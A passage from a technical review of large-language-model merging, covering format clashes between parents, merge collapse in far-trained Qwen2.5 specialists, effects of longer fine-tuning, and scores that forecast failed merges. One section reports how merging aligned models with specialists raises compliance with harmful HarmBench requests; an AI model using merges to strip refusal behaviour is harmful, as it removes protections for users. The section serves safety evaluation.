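| RAIN-Merging | 48.11 | 55.59 |

SLERP matched task arithmetic on instruction following and scored 1.4 points higher on reasoning. Neither method's scores were far from the reasoning parent's. RAIN-Merging scored higher on both measures, and its outputs were never missing a closing marker. When the merge did not protect the markers, its reasoning score dropped to 52.44, so part of the gain comes from preserving the layout.

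RAIN-Merging settles the conflict before the merge by adopting one parent's convention. It then recovers some of the other parent's skill at following instructions, but the merged model still scored almost five points below that parent. On mathematics problems with extra formatting rules, the merged model gave the right answer and followed the rules 20.48% of the time, only slightly more than the instruction-following parent (19.76%) and well above the reasoning parent (12.62%).

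Plain averaging can also produce a merged model that switches abruptly from one parent's response format to the other's as their shares change. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) merged two models with 671 billion weights each: DeepSeek-V3-0324, which answers directly, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first. The researchers forced every response to begin with the marker that opens a reasoning section and counted how often the closing marker appeared. Merges with an R1 share of at least 0.504 usually produced it, and those with a smaller share generally did not. General ability changed gradually, and none of the merges was broken.

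A sharp switch near the middle resembles the one-weight example, where the output changes sign at t = 0.5. If B's weight were −0.5 instead of −1, the switch would come at t = 2/3. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, which merged pairs of Qwen3 models by weighted averaging and by SLERP, reasoning accuracy and answer length rose rapidly when the reasoning model's share reached about 0.6 to 0.7.

A single switch doesn't explain all of those results. For the larger Qwen3 pair, accuracy on the easiest of three mathematics competitions rose between shares of 0.60 and 0.63, while accuracy on the hardest began to improve only at about 0.69. The study suggests, without mathematical support, that a merge resembles a checkpoint partway through the training that turned a direct model into a reasoning one, and that harder problems need more of that training.

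None of the Qwen3 averages collapsed either. Mathematics tests are scored on the final answer, whatever its layout, so a clash of layouts doesn't necessarily lower the score. In creative writing, however, some merges lost points because they mixed the two styles or left stray markers in the text. Human readers found no decline in the writing itself.

A compromise can be the goal when the parents differ only in degree. If one writes long answers and the other short ones, medium-length answers may suit many users. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes Personalized Soups, a method that merges models after training so that users can set their own balance of preferences. There may be no useful compromise when the parents sort in opposite directions, or when one refuses a request that the other fulfills.

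### Refusing and complying

Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests, a process usually called safety alignment. Fine-tuning such a model for another purpose can make it refuse less often, even when the new data is harmless. A merge may then combine a parent that refuses a request with one that complies.

Two early studies had different results. Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found that including one poorly aligned model in a merge could compromise the safety of the result. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) averaged aligned models with their own fine-tuned versions. This often reduced harmful responses to nearly the aligned model's level while keeping or improving performance on the new task. But their fine-tuning data was benign, so the fine-tuned models had never been taught to comply with requests that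 the aligned models refused.

More recent tests with separately trained specialists found partial losses of safety. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged the aligned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with models specialised in mathematics or programming, and measured how often each model complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The aligned parent complied with 21.5%, the mathematics parent with 42% and the programming parent with 61.25%. When the models were merged by adding task vectors, the merge with mathematics complied with 26.5% and the merge with programming with 38%.

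The merged rates lie between those of the parents, even though the model either refuses a request or complies with it. Some requests probably trigger a strong refusal in the aligned parent that survives the merge, while others trigger a weak one that the second parent's update overturns. The loss can be avoided. Model Stock, another method the team tested, produced a merge with the programming model that complied with only 17.25% of the requests, fewer than the aligned parent.

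Moving an aligned model back towards its base model has a similar effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this with instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the base model's share increased, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell and then settled near the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed.

The study argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. The second finding doesn't establish this, because a knowledge test doesn't measure whether a model will help someone use that knowledge. A merged model could refuse harmful instructions as rarely as the base model does and still follow them more competently.

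Refusal can also dominate a merged model. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT on different safety tasks. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and the other learned to refuse jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They merged the copies with equal weights. Because the refusal model had trained on far more data, they repeated the experiment with equal amounts, about 9,000 examples each.

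| Model | Grading accuracy (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Grading accuracy, equal data (%) | Jailbreaks refused, equal data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 10.5 | 58.8 |

SLERP made no difference because every layer was so close to the base that the software fell back to linear interpolation. The task vectors were again nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011. Choudhary and colleagues blame the vectors' unequal lengths, since the refusal update was four to five times longer than the grading update in every layer.

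Choudhary and colleagues' control experiment weakens this explanation. Equalizing the training data removed most of the refusal model's largest weight changes, yet the linear and SLERP merges still graded at most 10.5% of prompts correctly. The researchers think the experiment supports their account because a different method, DARE-TIES, then graded more prompts correctly (20.0%) and refused less often (29.2%). They acknowledge that the retrained refusal model was also weaker on its own, so retraining had reduced its skill as well as the size of its weight update.

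Conflicting answers may explain more of the result. One parent responds to a harmful prompt with a grade and the other with a refusal, and each had almost completely lost the other's response. The merges also scored well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four grades, which suggests that they often gave no valid grade. If so, the merged weights may retain some knowledge of harmfulness that the answers don't show. Prompting the merged models to give only a grade could test this, if they still followed the instruction.

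## Parents trained far from their base

Two parents can give the same answer to every question and still merge badly if training has moved their weights too far from the base. The quadratic estimate of merging damage is reliable only over short distances. Ordinary fine-tuning usually stays within that range, but some public specialist models are much farther from the base because their developers continued pretraining it on a large new collection of text instead of lightly fine-tuning it.

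### The Qwen Math and Coder collapse

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) merges two specialists that Alibaba's Qwen team built from Qwen2.5-7B, one for mathematics and one for programming. The paper compares the models on six tests: school mathematics, science, exams in many subjects, questions that invite common misconceptions, sentence completion and pronoun resolution. The base averaged 68.0%, the mathematics parent 61.5%, the programming parent 64.8% and the merged model 49.5%.

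This merge changed the base less than an ordinary average would. Lee and colleagues shortened the longer task vector to match the other, averaged the two, and multiplied the average by a coefficient c before adding it to the base. At c = 0.5, their default for two parents, the merge adds each task vector at no more than a quarter of its original length. They merged only the MLP weights and kept the base's attention weights. The table shows the results as c increases, with a standard SLERP merge in the last row.

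| Merge | Length of the update (average at c = 1 is 1) | Mean of six tests (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 68.0 | 8.6 |
| Average, c = 0.3 | 0.3 | 63.4 | – |
| Average, c = 0.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 46.7 |
| Average, c = 0.7 | 0.7 | 35.1 | 961 |
| Average, c = 1 | 1 | 28.8 | 460,000 |
| SLERP, t = 0.5 | 1.27 | 30.0 | 1,000,000 |

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, in this case Wikipedia articles. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N positions

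perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Lower perplexity is better. The base's 8.6 means that it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 9. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, which *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives as 151,646 tokens. The SLERP merge, with a perplexity of about a million, does worse than guessing uniformly because it gives the wrong tokens high probability. The merge's mean score of 30.0 on the six tests is close to chance, since guessing would earn about 25% on the four-option tests, 50% on the two-option one and almost nothing on mathematics.

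SLERP scored almost 20 points below the average at c = 0.5, but this does not show that the arc is worse than the straight line. Lee and colleagues ran SLERP in its usual form, without the coefficient or the length adjustment, so its update was about 2.5 times as long as the update that scored 49.5. The average at c = 1 is a closer match, and it also collapsed. Lee and colleagues note that SLERP here gives nearly the same weights as a full average of the original task vectors.

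The length adjustment accounts for only part of the factor of 1.27. The cosine between the task vectors is 0.26, so undoing the adjustment would lengthen the average by about 10%. The rest of the factor may come from weights outside the MLP layers, which a standard SLERP merge also changes.

The coding results don't show which method is better either. Under a chat-style prompt, the SLERP merge and the average at c = 0.5 both solved no problems on four coding tests, where the base model solved 58% to 70%. With plain code-completion prompts, the same average solved 13.4% of one set and 27.4% of another. The failed merges produced runs of zeros, fragments in several languages, empty code blocks or repetitions of the prompt.

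The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, so the table can also be used to check the quadratic estimate. At c = 0.5, the merge adds 1.7 to the base's loss on Wikipedia text. If damage grew with the square of the distance, the merge would add 3.3 at c = 0.7 and 6.8 at c = 1. The measured increases were 4.7 and 10.9, so the quadratic estimate is much too low for these parents.

### Why these parents are so far apart

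Hui and colleagues made the programming model by continuing to pretrain Qwen2.5 on about 5.5 trillion tokens, of which 70% were code, 20% general text and 10% mathematics. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same approach for the mathematics model, with more than a trillion tokens of web pages, exam questions and synthetic problems. Ordinary fine-tuning often produces a specialist from only thousands of examples.

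Lee and colleagues computed an interference score for each pair of parents. At a fixed coefficient and after the length adjustment, the score is proportional to the distance between the parents' task vectors. The score for Math and Coder was about 160 times the score for two specialists that the team fine-tuned from the same base. Merging the two specialists did no harm, as the merged model averaged 68.4 and the base averaged 68.1.

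The directions of the two task vectors do not explain the difference. The vectors have opposite signs in about 42% of the weights, but their cosine similarity is 0.26, so they are more closely aligned than the nearly perpendicular task vectors of many parents that merge well.

Contradictory answers don't explain most of the drop in performance either. When the models wrote out solutions to the school mathematics problems, the mathematics parent solved 83.8%, the programming parent 82.4% and the average at c = 0.5 only 23.0%, so a merge that copied either parent would have done well. Prediction of ordinary Wikipedia text also collapsed, although the parents seem unlikely to have learned conflicting conventions for it.

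Another merge in the study suggests that merging can fail even when the parents don't have different skills. Lee and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-Coder with its own instruction-following version, using the original Qwen2.5-7B as the base. The two task vectors were almost the same, so at c = 0.5 the merge was close to the halfway point between Qwen2.5-7B and Coder. It scored 39.3, nearly 29 points below the base. Dilution within a single low-loss region should lose only part of what training gained, so a score this far below the base looks more like the result of a loss barrier between Qwen2.5-7B and its descendant Coder.

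By contrast, the Qwen2.5-7B merges of Sigrist and Waldis mostly scored between their parents. One possible reason for the difference is that Lee and colleagues moved the MLP weights towards Coder but left the attention weights at the base, and the two sets of weights may not work well together. This can't be the whole explanation if the failed SLERP merge covered every layer, as SLERP merges normally do.

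Which checkpoint a parent was trained from may matter too. Yang and colleagues started the previous generation of mathematics models from intermediate checkpoints of the general models. If the Qwen team did something similar for Coder, the public Qwen2.5-7B would be related to Coder's starting point but not identical to it, and the line between Qwen2.5-7B and Coder would cross weights that the model did not pass through during training.

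A far-trained parent doesn't always ruin a merge. A three-way merge of Math, Coder and the lightly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 68.6. The length adjustment shortens every task vector to match the shortest, which was Instruct's, so the Math and Coder vectors shrank to a tiny fraction of their trained length. The merge worked because it stayed near the base, and it probably kept little of what the trillions of training tokens had added.

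### Turning a harmless merge into a harmful one

Math and Coder differ from lightly fine-tuned parents in many ways besides their distance from the base. To control the amount of training, Lee and colleagues built their own pair from Qwen2.5-1.5B. They continued pretraining one copy on Japanese web text and the other on titles and abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They trained all the weights and scored the pair every 500 steps, each of which used about 260,000 tokens.

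In the first phase, each copy trained on one billion tokens at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The interference score grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens, so four times as much training roughly doubled it. At the end of the phase, the merged model averaged 55.4 on the six tests and the base averaged 56.1, a difference within the noise.

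Square-root growth is typical of a random walk, in which steps in unrelated directions mostly cancel. Much of the parents' movement apart may be random in this way, though not all of it, since both improve in their domains. Lee and colleagues extended the fitted curve and estimated that, at this learning rate, the pair would reach the danger threshold after about 7.5 billion tokens and the level of the known collapses after about 36 billion.

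They then raised the learning rate fivefold and trained each copy on about another billion tokens. Both parents improved in their own domains, with the Japanese specialist's perplexity on Japanese text falling from 16.7 to 12.2 and the biomedical specialist's perplexity on PubMed text falling from 7.2 to 7.0. The merged model's score fell to 35.8, which is 20.3 points below the base, as the team had predicted before testing it.

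The final interference score was 7.4 times its value after the first phase. Random steps five times as long as before would have raised it to about 5.2 times that value. The higher learning rate therefore accounts for most of the increase, and the rest may have come from steps cancelling each other less than before.

This result is the clearest evidence that more training can turn a harmless merge into a harmful one when the parents have unrelated subjects. But it covers only one pair of small models, and the second phase changed the learning rate, the amount of training and the state of the optimiser (the software that computes each step) all at once. Perplexity in a parent's own domain also doesn't show whether the parent kept its general abilities. If the high learning rate had made the Japanese specialist worse at English questions, part of the 20.3 points would come from a weaker parent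 rather than the merge.

A high learning rate alone isn't enough. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-7B specialists at ten times their usual rate. The interference score rose about eightfold but was still one-nineteenth of the Math and Coder score. The merge scored 68.8, compared with 68.1 for the base.

### An early warning from GPT-2

Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024), in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, had already described a trade-off between specialising parents and being able to combine them. They fine-tuned two copies of the 124-million-weight GPT-2, one on mathematical word problems and the other on code, training only the MLP layers. They tested combinations of the two models on problems that require both skills, such as writing a program to solve a word problem.

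As training continued, each parent kept improving on its own data. The combined model's loss on the joint task fell quickly at first, then gradually rose as further specialisation made the parents less useful together.

The combined model in this experiment did not have averaged weights. Pari and colleagues kept both parents' MLP layers and averaged their outputs at every layer l:

x⁽ˡ⁾ = α E_A⁽ˡ⁾(x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) + (1 − α) E_B⁽ˡ⁾(x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

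Activation interpolation runs both parents' MLP layers, E_A and E_B, on every input and mixes their outputs in a proportion set by α, a fixed number between 0 and 1. LERP and SLERP interpolate the weights instead, so the rising curve is only indirect evidence about them, although it does show that the parents' internal values became harder to combine.

To measure this, the researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same inputs. Suppose n inputs go through both networks, and the internal values at one layer form the rows of matrices X and Y. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are tables that show how similar each pair of inputs looks to each network. After centring both tables, so that every row and column averages zero, CKA is

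CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) tr(LL))

where tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A value of 1 means that both networks group the inputs in the same way, and a value near 0 means that their groupings are unrelated.

The parents' CKA, a measure of how similar their internal representations are, fell as they specialised. The merged model's loss was lowest at intermediate CKA, where the parents had learned something new but still represented text in similar ways, and rose on either side. This held on both the joint task and general web text. Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning to keep the parents compatible didn't improve the merged results.

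Renumbering a layer's units does not change CKA, so the two small networks with swapped units from the first section would have a CKA of 1 even though their average fails completely. A high CKA therefore does not guarantee a good merge. A falling CKA is more informative for parents that share a base, since their units start out aligned.

Pari and colleagues tested weight interpolation only in a separate comparison of methods. LERP, SLERP and activation interpolation all performed worse than routing, in which a small trained layer called a router sets how much of each parent's output to use for each token. Using a separate router at every layer worked better than using one for the whole network, and adding the base model as a third option helped further. Letting routers also use the next layer's MLPs clearly improved results, but reaching one layer farther added little, possibly because layers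 far apart in the network had low CKA.

Fine-tuning the base directly on the joint task reached a loss of 1.04, while even the best routed model reached only 1.17 (perplexities of about 2.8 and 3.2). Fine-tuning also won on two coding tasks, with losses of 0.91 against 1.10 and 1.01 against 1.36. It could adjust far more weights than the routers could, so the comparison doesn't show that the parents lacked useful knowledge. Still, the results show that a developer with data for the joint task should try fine-tuning on it first.

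### Does longer fine-tuning harm a merge?

Most developers who merge models use fine-tuned parents, not models that have trained on trillions of extra tokens. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuned parents also merge worse after longer training.

In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) found that parents fine-tuned for longer often merge worse. They fine-tuned CLIP on eight image tasks and the language model T5 on seven text tasks, for between 2 and 2,048 steps. With fully fine-tuned CLIP models, scaled addition of the task vectors reached 72.7% accuracy at 256 steps but 69.8% at 2,048, although the specialists improved from 88.4% to 90.0%. T5 and larger versions of it followed the same pattern.

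Unlike the other methods, plain averaging did not lose accuracy with longer training when the models were fully fine-tuned, though it generally scored lower. This may be because averaging dilutes the updates. With eight parents, it keeps only an eighth of each one, so a larger update helps each skill survive while the others' updates remain weak. Scaled addition applies the updates more strongly, so it has less to gain from larger ones.

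LoRA adapters lost more with longer training. The plain average of the CLIP adapters fell from 65.4% at 128 training steps to 60.3% at 2,048, and the TIES merge fell from 66.9% to 50.7%. Higher-rank adapters, which can change the weights more freely, lost less.

Horoi and colleagues trace the drop in accuracy after merging to difficult training examples. Late in training, the hardest tenth of the images accounted for more than half of the total loss. To measure memorisation, they compared a model's confidence on an image when it had trained on that image with its confidence when it had not. For hard images this gap grew from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048, while for easy ones it stayed near zero. The hardest 30% of images made up more than half of those that the specialists classified correctly but the merged model got wrong.

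This evidence supports the idea that late training stores fragile knowledge, but it does not show that the knowledge itself ruins the merge. Removing the hardest images from the training data made the merged models worse. Some memorisation evidently helps, but its benefit may be smaller than the damage from the extra movement of the weights.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained adapters on newer language models, Qwen 3.5 with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights, for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety. For each specialist they found the point where loss on held-out data was lowest, then continued training to five times that length. By the end, the plain average of all five specialists had lost 14 to 23 points, averaged over the four domains other than safety. The worst losses were in mathematics, where the merge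 at 4 billion weights fell from 64.8% to 20.3%, below the base model's 61.6%.

In Kozodoi and colleagues' study, unlike in Horoi and colleagues', TIES scores improved by 2.5 to 8.7 points with training past the usual stopping point. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their higher adapter rank (16 against 8), larger models and constant learning rate may explain the difference. They chose the best training length separately for each domain, so no single merged model achieved all of their best scores.

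The reason for the average's decline is less clear. Kozodoi and colleagues found that the loss barrier between pairs of specialists grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35, and concluded that the adapters had remained in one low-loss region. But a moderate barrier between two parents is weak evidence about a merge of five. The parents had also learned different answer styles from different datasets, so longer training may have strengthened conflicting conventions. The researchers describe the result as a single adapter, so they may have averaged the two small matrices of each adapter separately. Horoi and colleagues warn against this, and it alone could have damaged the merge.

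Gilestro replied to both studies with an experiment that excluded conflict by training pairs of LoRA specialists on separate tasks with no contradictory answers, for 1 to 12 epochs (passes through the training data). Longer training improved the merged model in all three runs, from 0.76 to 0.95 on the parents' own tasks. The image classifiers with complementary classes merged equally well at every training length, up to 6.4 times as long as the base had trained. Gilestro concludes that conflicting conventions, not distance, break merges.

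The set-ups differ enough that all of these results can be correct.

| Experiment | Parents in the merge | Weights trained | Learning rate | Longest training | Effect on the averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horoi and colleagues, CLIP | 8 | All | 10⁻⁵, then decaying | 2,048 steps | No decline |
| Horoi and colleagues, CLIP adapters | 8 | LoRA, rank 8 | 10⁻⁴ | 2,048 steps | 65.4 to 60.3 |
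| Kozodoi and colleagues | 5 | LoRA, rank 16 | 2 × 10⁻⁴, constant | 5 times the usual length | 14 to 23 points lost |
| Gilestro | 2 | LoRA, rank 16 | – | 12 epochs | 0.76 to 0.95 |
| Lee and colleagues, Japanese and biomedical | 2 | All | 10⁻⁴, then 5 × 10⁻⁴ | About 2 billion tokens | 55.4 to 35.8 |

The learning rates in the table aren't directly comparable because the same rate moves a full weight matrix and a pair of small adapter matrices by different amounts. The distance between the parents' task vectors would be a better measure, but the studies don't report it in a common unit.

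Longer training can help one merge and harm another. Suppose parent A's skill works when a certain weight is at least 0.6 above its base value. Short training raises the weight by 1, so averaging A with a parent that leaves the weight unchanged gives an increase of only 0.5, and the skill fails. Longer training raises it by 2, so the average keeps an increase of 1 and the skill works. However, longer training may also change weights in both parents that general ability depends on, though neither task needs them. These changes do no visible harm until they exceed what the network tolerates.

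The conditions in Gilestro's experiment probably favoured longer training. With only two parents, each keeps half of its update. The tasks came from a program that generates puzzles with exact answers, so there were few mislabelled or unusual examples to memorise, which removes the mechanism Horoi and colleagues propose. A rank-16 adapter also limits which changes training can make. The result supports training two compatible specialists for longer before averaging them. It doesn't support the general claim that distance is harmless, because Math and Coder could both solve mathematics problems that their merge could not.

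Adapters don't guarantee a safe merge either, given the losses in the other two studies. Lee and colleagues ran a related test on Math and Coder, keeping only the eight largest directions of change in each weight matrix. The average at c = 0.5 then scored 65.1 instead of 49.5. The reduced updates resemble rank-8 adapters, but removing the other directions also shortened them, so the gain could come from the lower rank or the shorter length.

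Horoi and colleagues' results suggest that developers who train several parents and plan to add their task vectors at a tuned strength may benefit from stopping training early. They stopped each T5 specialist soon after its accuracy on held-out data stopped improving, which took 269 steps on average. Adding the task vectors then gave 74.0% accuracy, against 70.1% for specialists trained for 2,048 steps. With plain averaging, early stopping lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 62.8%. Horoi and colleagues also recommend publishing checkpoints from the middle of training, so that people who merge public models can choose an earlier one.

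## Forecasting a failed merge before making it

Computing a merge takes minutes, but testing it on several benchmarks takes much longer. A catalogue of 85 models already contains 3,570 possible pairs, and there would be many more if developers published checkpoints from the middle of training. A forecast based only on the parents could rule out most pairs. Researchers have tried to make such forecasts from the parents' weights and from their answers.

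### The interference score, step by step

Lee and colleagues, who documented the Math and Coder collapse, base their forecast on what averaging removes from the task vectors. Suppose that training changed the same weight by a in one parent and by b in the other. The mean of the two squared changes, which they call power, is (a² + b²)/2. The merge keeps only the average change, (a + b)/2, so the power it loses is

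(a² + b²)/2 − ((a + b)/2)² = ((a − b)/2)²

The right-hand side is the variance of a and b, so the variance at each weight equals the power that averaging removes. The same holds for any number of parents. Lee and colleagues call this variance "interference", although it measures how much the updates differ, not how much harm they do.

The next step needs an assumption. Each parent's change is supposed to consist of a useful part that all parents share and a random disturbance with variance v, independent from one parent to the next. Averaging K parents cuts the variance of the disturbance to v/K. With the merge coefficient c, the standard deviation of the disturbance becomes c√(v/K). Nobody can observe v directly, so the score replaces it with Ī, the mean interference over all the merged weights:

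score = c √(Ī / K)

In this example, two parents changed four weights, with all changes given in thousandths. Their task vectors have the same length, so the length adjustment from the previous section has no effect.

| Weight | A's change | B's change | Average | Power before averaging | Power after averaging | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
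| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The mean interference is 4.5/4 = 1.125. With c = 0.5 and two parents, the score is 0.5 × √(1.125/2) = 0.375, also in thousandths. This is below the danger threshold of 1.9, so the merge should be safe. Doubling both task vectors, or doubling c, would double the score.

Half of the interference comes from weight 4, which only B changed. The noise model treats that change as a disturbance, but it could just as well be part of B's special skill. The score is therefore a rough estimate, and its usefulness depends on how well it predicts real merges. Computing it for a model with seven billion weights takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor and requires no data.

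### The record over 22 merges

Lee and colleagues tested the score on 22 merges of two to eight parents from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. They called a merge destructive if it fell more than 10 points below the base on the six tests or had a perplexity above 100, and harmless if it came within a point of the base or beat it. Seven merges were destructive and fifteen were harmless. The score exceeded the threshold for five of the destructive merges and none of the harmless ones.

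The table lists the seven collapses and, in the last row, the harmless merge with the highest score. R1-Distill is a reasoning model, and Math-PRM grades the steps of mathematical solutions.

| Merge | Score (thousandths) | Base (%) | Merged model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese + biomedical, 1.5B, after the higher learning rate | 5.19 | 56.1 | 35.8 |
| Math + Coder, 1.5B | 4.94 | 56.3 | 37.1 |
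| Math + Coder, 7B | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| R1-Distill + Coder, 7B | 4.24 | 68.1 | 49.7 |
| Math-PRM + Coder, 7B | 4.17 | 68.1 | 53.7 |
| Math + Finance, 7B | 0.653 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Coder + Coder-Instruct, 7B | 0.190 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek mathematics + chat, 7B (harmless) | 0.228 | 46.8 | 48.1 |

The team set the threshold after measuring nine merges, then used it unchanged to predict the outcomes of fourteen more. Twelve predictions were right. Nine of the fourteen merges were harmless, so always guessing "harmless" would have been right nine times. Using the score, the team also correctly predicted three collapses, with no false alarms.

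The score predicted five of the seven collapses, but all seven involved Qwen2.5 models. Four of the five had a version of Coder as a parent, and the fifth was the pair that the team trained to collapse. None of the Llama, Mistral or DeepSeek merges failed, so the score's ability to predict a collapse in those families is untested.

The threshold's position is also uncertain. The Japanese and biomedical merge was harmless at a score of 0.70, and no merge at the default coefficient scored between that and 4.17, so any threshold in this range would have given the same results. The Math and Coder merge at a non-default coefficient of c = 0.3 would score about 2.6. It lost 4.6 points, which suggests that the damage grows gradually.

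The score needs one more correction for ordinary LERP or SLERP. Merging two parents at t = 0.5 applies the full average (c = 1) with no length adjustment, so the score is at least twice that of the same pair under Lee and colleagues' default settings. Their 22 tests do not establish whether the same threshold separates good merges from bad ones at c = 1 without length adjustment.

### The two collapses it missed

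Coder and Coder-Instruct have almost identical task vectors, and identical vectors have zero variance regardless of their length. The score was therefore close to zero, even though the merge fell about halfway between the base and Coder, where the network performs poorly.

Lee and colleagues don't explain the other miss, Math with Finance, but their figures suggest the same cause. When they computed the score with total power in place of interference, every collapse scored at least 21 times as high as any harmless merge. One harmless merge had an interference score of 0.228, and total power can't be smaller than interference, so Math with Finance, which collapsed, must have scored at least 4.8 on total power. Its interference score was only 0.653. Because scores grow with the square root of power, interference made up less than 2% of the pair's total power. The two parents must have changed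 the base in nearly the same way, as they would if the finance model had been fine-tuned from the mathematics model.

Total power and the power that remains after averaging therefore both separate the failed merges from the successful ones in all 22 cases, and both beat the score that the paper proposes. Lee and colleagues made this comparison with the outcomes already known, so it needs a test on new merges. Power can also raise false alarms. If two identical parents merge at c = 1, the result is that same parent, which works, yet its power is as high as before. The interference score is right in this case but wrong for the same pair at c = 0.5. Neither statistic indicates whether the loss is high at the point between the models.

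### Why measures of direction mislead

Lee and colleagues found that pairs with more sign disagreement merge better, even though several popular merging methods try to resolve it. They tested both the share of power that averaging removes, which closely tracks sign disagreement, and the share of interference that comes from opposing signs. In the four-weight example, the second share is 1/4.5, or 22%, all of it from weight 2.

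A useful predictor should give a collapsed merge a higher value than a harmless one. Across all pairs of one collapsed and one harmless merge, the interference score did so in 98% of cases, the share of power removed in 8%, and the share due to opposing signs in 25%. Random guessing would do so in 50%.

Neither share measures the length of the task vectors. Two short, unrelated task vectors disagree in sign at about half of their weights, and merging them still works because the changes are tiny. Math and Coder disagree at only 42% of weights, but their changes are far larger. Adding parents also raises the share due to opposing signs, which rose from 0.34 with two specialists to 0.70 with eight, all fine-tuned with one recipe. Every one of those merges stayed within a point of the base model.

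Treating agreement on these measures as a warning sign would probably be a mistake. The collapsed pairs agree more because their parents share part of their history or went through similar long pretraining. Pairs that agree because they learned the same task, like the ingredients of a model soup, merge very well.

Cosine similarity has the same weakness. McClendon's two reinforcement-learning specialists had a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10, and McClendon checked whether the use of LoRA adapters could explain such a low value. Pairs of random adapters of the same shape had cosines below 0.0001, while two checkpoints from a single training run reached about 0.8. The specialists' small overlap was therefore real, and it came from training, which raised the cosine from 0.002 after one iteration to 0.103 after nine while the task vectors grew about fourfold.

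This growth makes a low cosine ambiguous, because the parents may have learned unrelated things or one of them may have learned hardly anything. McClendon considered choosing the checkpoints to merge by rewarding ability and penalising the cosine. With a light penalty, the rule chose the checkpoints that were already best. A penalty heavy enough to change the choice selected a barely trained version of one specialist.

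One pair of specialists can't show whether cosine predicts merge success in general, and the studies McClendon reviews disagree. In one, researchers raised the cosine between task vectors without changing either parent's performance, and the merged model collapsed. Another found only a weak link between cosine and the gain from merging.

### Asking the parents the same questions

Gilestro tried to predict the merge penalty from the parents' behaviour. The merge penalty is the accuracy that the merged model loses compared with sending each task to the parent trained for it. The experiment used 39 pairs of LoRA specialists, made from 13 training conditions with three runs each. Some pairs learned contradictory answers to the same prompts, others learned the same answers to the same prompts, and others trained for longer on separate tasks.

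Before merging, Gilestro asked both parents the same questions, which were not chosen to reveal the conflict, and counted how often their answers differed. This count had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the merge penalty, on a scale from −1 for exactly reversed orderings to 1 for identical ones. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.40 when Gilestro left out each condition in turn and predicted it from the rest.

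A correlation of 0.45 is moderate, so the count can help rank pairs but can't determine how any one merge will turn out. This is partly because disagreement can have harmless causes. If A knows an answer and B is guessing, they will often disagree, but merging them may still help. Gilestro expected to do better by counting only disagreements in which both parents were confident, but the correlation hardly changed, at 0.46.

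The distance and the cosine between the two weight updates had no detectable link with the penalty. The alignment of the two tasks' gradients at the base model predicted it with intermediate strength. This ranking is provisional because, with only 13 conditions, the differences between the predictors weren't statistically significant.

In an initial set of pairs that varied only the amount of conflict and the length of training, cosine had a correlation of 0.60 with the penalty, the highest of any measure. But the parents with conflicting answers in that set had also trained on the same prompts, which alone pushes two updates in similar directions, so the cosine reflected shared training data. When Gilestro added pairs that shared prompts but agreed on the answers, the correlation fell to 0.03.

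Earlier studies of merge prediction could contain the same flaw. Among existing specialists, related tasks tend to share data and also tend to have clashing formats. A measure that detects only the shared data would then appear to predict failure, but it would stop working on a pair that shares data without a clash. Gilestro knows of no earlier study that included such pairs. Three recent studies also found that cosine was a poor guide and that measures of the parents' internal values or gradients did better. Those comparisons may be right, but the researchers either reported only correlations or tested the predictors on the merges used to choose them.

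### Interference measured in the merged model

Another approach is to build the merge and measure the interference in its outputs, as in the comparison of prompt formats. This is more a diagnosis than a forecast, but Zhu tested whether a quick measurement could replace a full evaluation, which would still save time.

The measurement uses four versions of the network, namely the base, the base plus each update alone, and the merge. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score. If the updates did not interact, the merge's scores would be

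scores with A + scores with B − scores of the base

Zhu converts both sets of scores into probabilities, measures the gap between them, and divides it by the change that the updates cause without interaction. A high ratio should mean heavy interference.

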